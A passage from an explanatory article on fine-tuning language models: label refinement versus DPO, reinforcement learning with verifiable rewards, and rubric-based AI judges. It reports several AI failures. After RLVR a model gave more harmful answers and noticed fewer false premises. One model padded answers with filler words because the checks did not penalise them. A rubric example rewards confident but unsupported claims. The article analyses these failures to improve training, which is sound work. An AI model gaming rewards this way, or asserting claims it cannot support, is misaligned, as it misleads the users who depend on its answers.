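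But the damage isn't equal. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small models to imitate unreliable people. A small model wrote demonstrations for a larger one, and a second version of the small model chose between the larger model's answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and general instructions.

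SFT worked fairly well even with flawed demonstrations. The larger model made fewer mistakes than the model that wrote its demonstrations, but it copied enough of those mistakes to do much worse than a model trained on correct answers. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then led to little or no further improvement. DPO did improve the same model when a perfect judge made the comparisons, so the problem was the unreliable comparisons.

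The researchers trace the failure to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A weak penalty let DPO learn the judge's mistakes, while a strong one kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied during SFT.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
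2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, since it might repeat memorised mistakes on its own half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to a limit of 15% of the file per round.
5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised file, then repeat.

Using a judge to decide which demonstrations to replace improves the dataset as long as the judge is right more than half the time. This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, but replacing demonstrations without consulting the judge made the model worse.

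Ye and colleagues also ran the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method called a random forest, described a natural forest that is missing from maps. In the comparison stage, the model's correct explanation replaced this one. Label refinement again did better than DPO. The results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, which suggests that people in a hurry could still recognise a good answer to these prompts when they hadn't written one. The experiments didn't include PPO, so they don't show that every form of RLHF would fail in the same way.

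The shop could use this method on its old emails. Staff would compare each saved reply with one from the model, keep the better one, and then use ordinary SFT to train the model on the replies they kept.

### Answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. In the simplest version, which Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) describe in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model usually writes out its reasoning first, but nobody has to demonstrate or judge it. The organisation needs only prompts and a way to check each answer, such as a known correct answer or a set of unit tests.

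JetBrains, which makes programming tools, chose this method for a 12-billion-parameter coding model, using about 260,000 prompts that covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have drowned out the useful signal. Their claim that every prompt had such a check is slightly overstated, because their system also included an AI judge for free-form answers.

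The table shows percentages for the version of the model that answers without lengthy reasoning. The false-premise test measures how often the model objects when a question assumes something false.

| Test | After SFT | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using tools over several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 29.9 | 41.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Noticing false premises | 24.0 | 18.0 |
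| Harmful answers (lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 |

The skills the verifiers checked improved a great deal, but the last two results got worse. Kojic and colleagues link the rise in harmful answers to a known side effect of preference optimisation, but this stage used RLVR, not preference pairs. A more likely explanation is that none of the six prompt categories was about safety, so training gave the model little reward for refusing.

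The model's style also drifted. In an early run, it began filling what should have been brief answers with "wait" and similar words, because the correctness checks didn't penalise them. After the researchers added a penalty, mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 without it. The shop would have the same trouble if it rewarded only the correct deadline, and might get accurate replies in an unsuitable tone.

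### The need for some initial success

RLVR can't teach a task at which the model always fails. Kojic and colleagues used a form of GRPO with 16 answers to each prompt. If only one answer is correct, training raises its probability and slightly lowers that of the others. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, no answer scores above the others and the model learns nothing. The researchers discarded these groups.

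If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

If a model generates 16 independent answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81% when the model succeeds one time in ten, 15% when it succeeds one time in a hundred, and 1.6% one time in a thousand. A team can compensate for rare success by generating more answers, but this doesn't help if the model never succeeds.

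OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, gives the same warning and advises testing the model before training to check that it scores between the minimum and the maximum. The correct answer should also be hard to guess. If the model only has to choose between "yes", "no" and "needs review", it will be right a third of the time by luck, and training will reinforce whatever faulty reasoning came before the guess.

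A short round of SFT is the usual way to get the first successes, and it also solved the cold start in preference training. Partial credit helps too. For some of its coding tasks, JetBrains rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed, so passing three tests out of ten scored higher than passing none.

Human comparisons have an advantage here because people can rank two failures. A clumsy half-turn looks more like a backflip than lying on the floor does, but a verifier that accepted only complete flips would score both zero. Christiano and colleagues saw this advantage in Enduro, a racing game in which random driving rarely overtakes another car. An agent trained on the game's score struggled to get started. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements did better.

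### Open-ended answers and scoring guides

Training on checkable problems does little for tasks without a single right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained to reason about mathematics were poor at chat and creative writing. They instead had models reason before replying to ordinary requests, and scored the replies with a reward model fitted to human preferences. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 44.0 on three chat tests, compared with 35.8 for the same model trained with RLHF but without the reasoning. This method extends reasoning to open-ended tasks, but unlike training on checkable problems, it needs preference data or a reward model that someone else has trained.

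An organisation with demonstrations might try using them to calculate a reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had a model write its reasoning, then rewarded it according to how probable that reasoning made the reference answer. The plain probability fails as a reward for long answers. Even if the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer's probability is below one in a billion, so the reward is almost zero. The logarithm of that probability is about −21, so improvements still change the reward noticeably.

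With the logarithm, the method matched or beat ordinary RLVR on mathematics with short answers. On long answers that no program could check, it only matched SFT, and the model nearly stopped reasoning. A team with good example replies but no checker would therefore gain nothing over SFT from the extra work.

An AI judge with a written rubric can reward open-ended answers without preference data. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security, and the judge scores each explanation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The judge's prompt includes the company's full security policy, a reference answer and several graded examples, so the judge has the information that the reward model in the reading experiment lacked.

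The graded examples also show how easily a guide can encourage the wrong behaviour. One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit, which its policy doesn't mention. An answer that says this needs review scores 1, one that asserts the data is encrypted scores 0.5, and the vaguer "All data is protected with encryption" scores 0.25. A model that hasn't yet learned to admit the gap would get a higher reward for replacing a vague statement with a specific claim that the policy doesn't support. The shop's guide should give zero to any reply that promises something missing from the returns policy.

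OpenAI advises first checking that experts agree when they work independently with the same information as the model. The shop could have two employees score the same 50 replies using a draft guide, then rewrite the rules that led to different scores. If they still disagree, an AI judge using the guide will apply one reading of it, which half the staff may not share.
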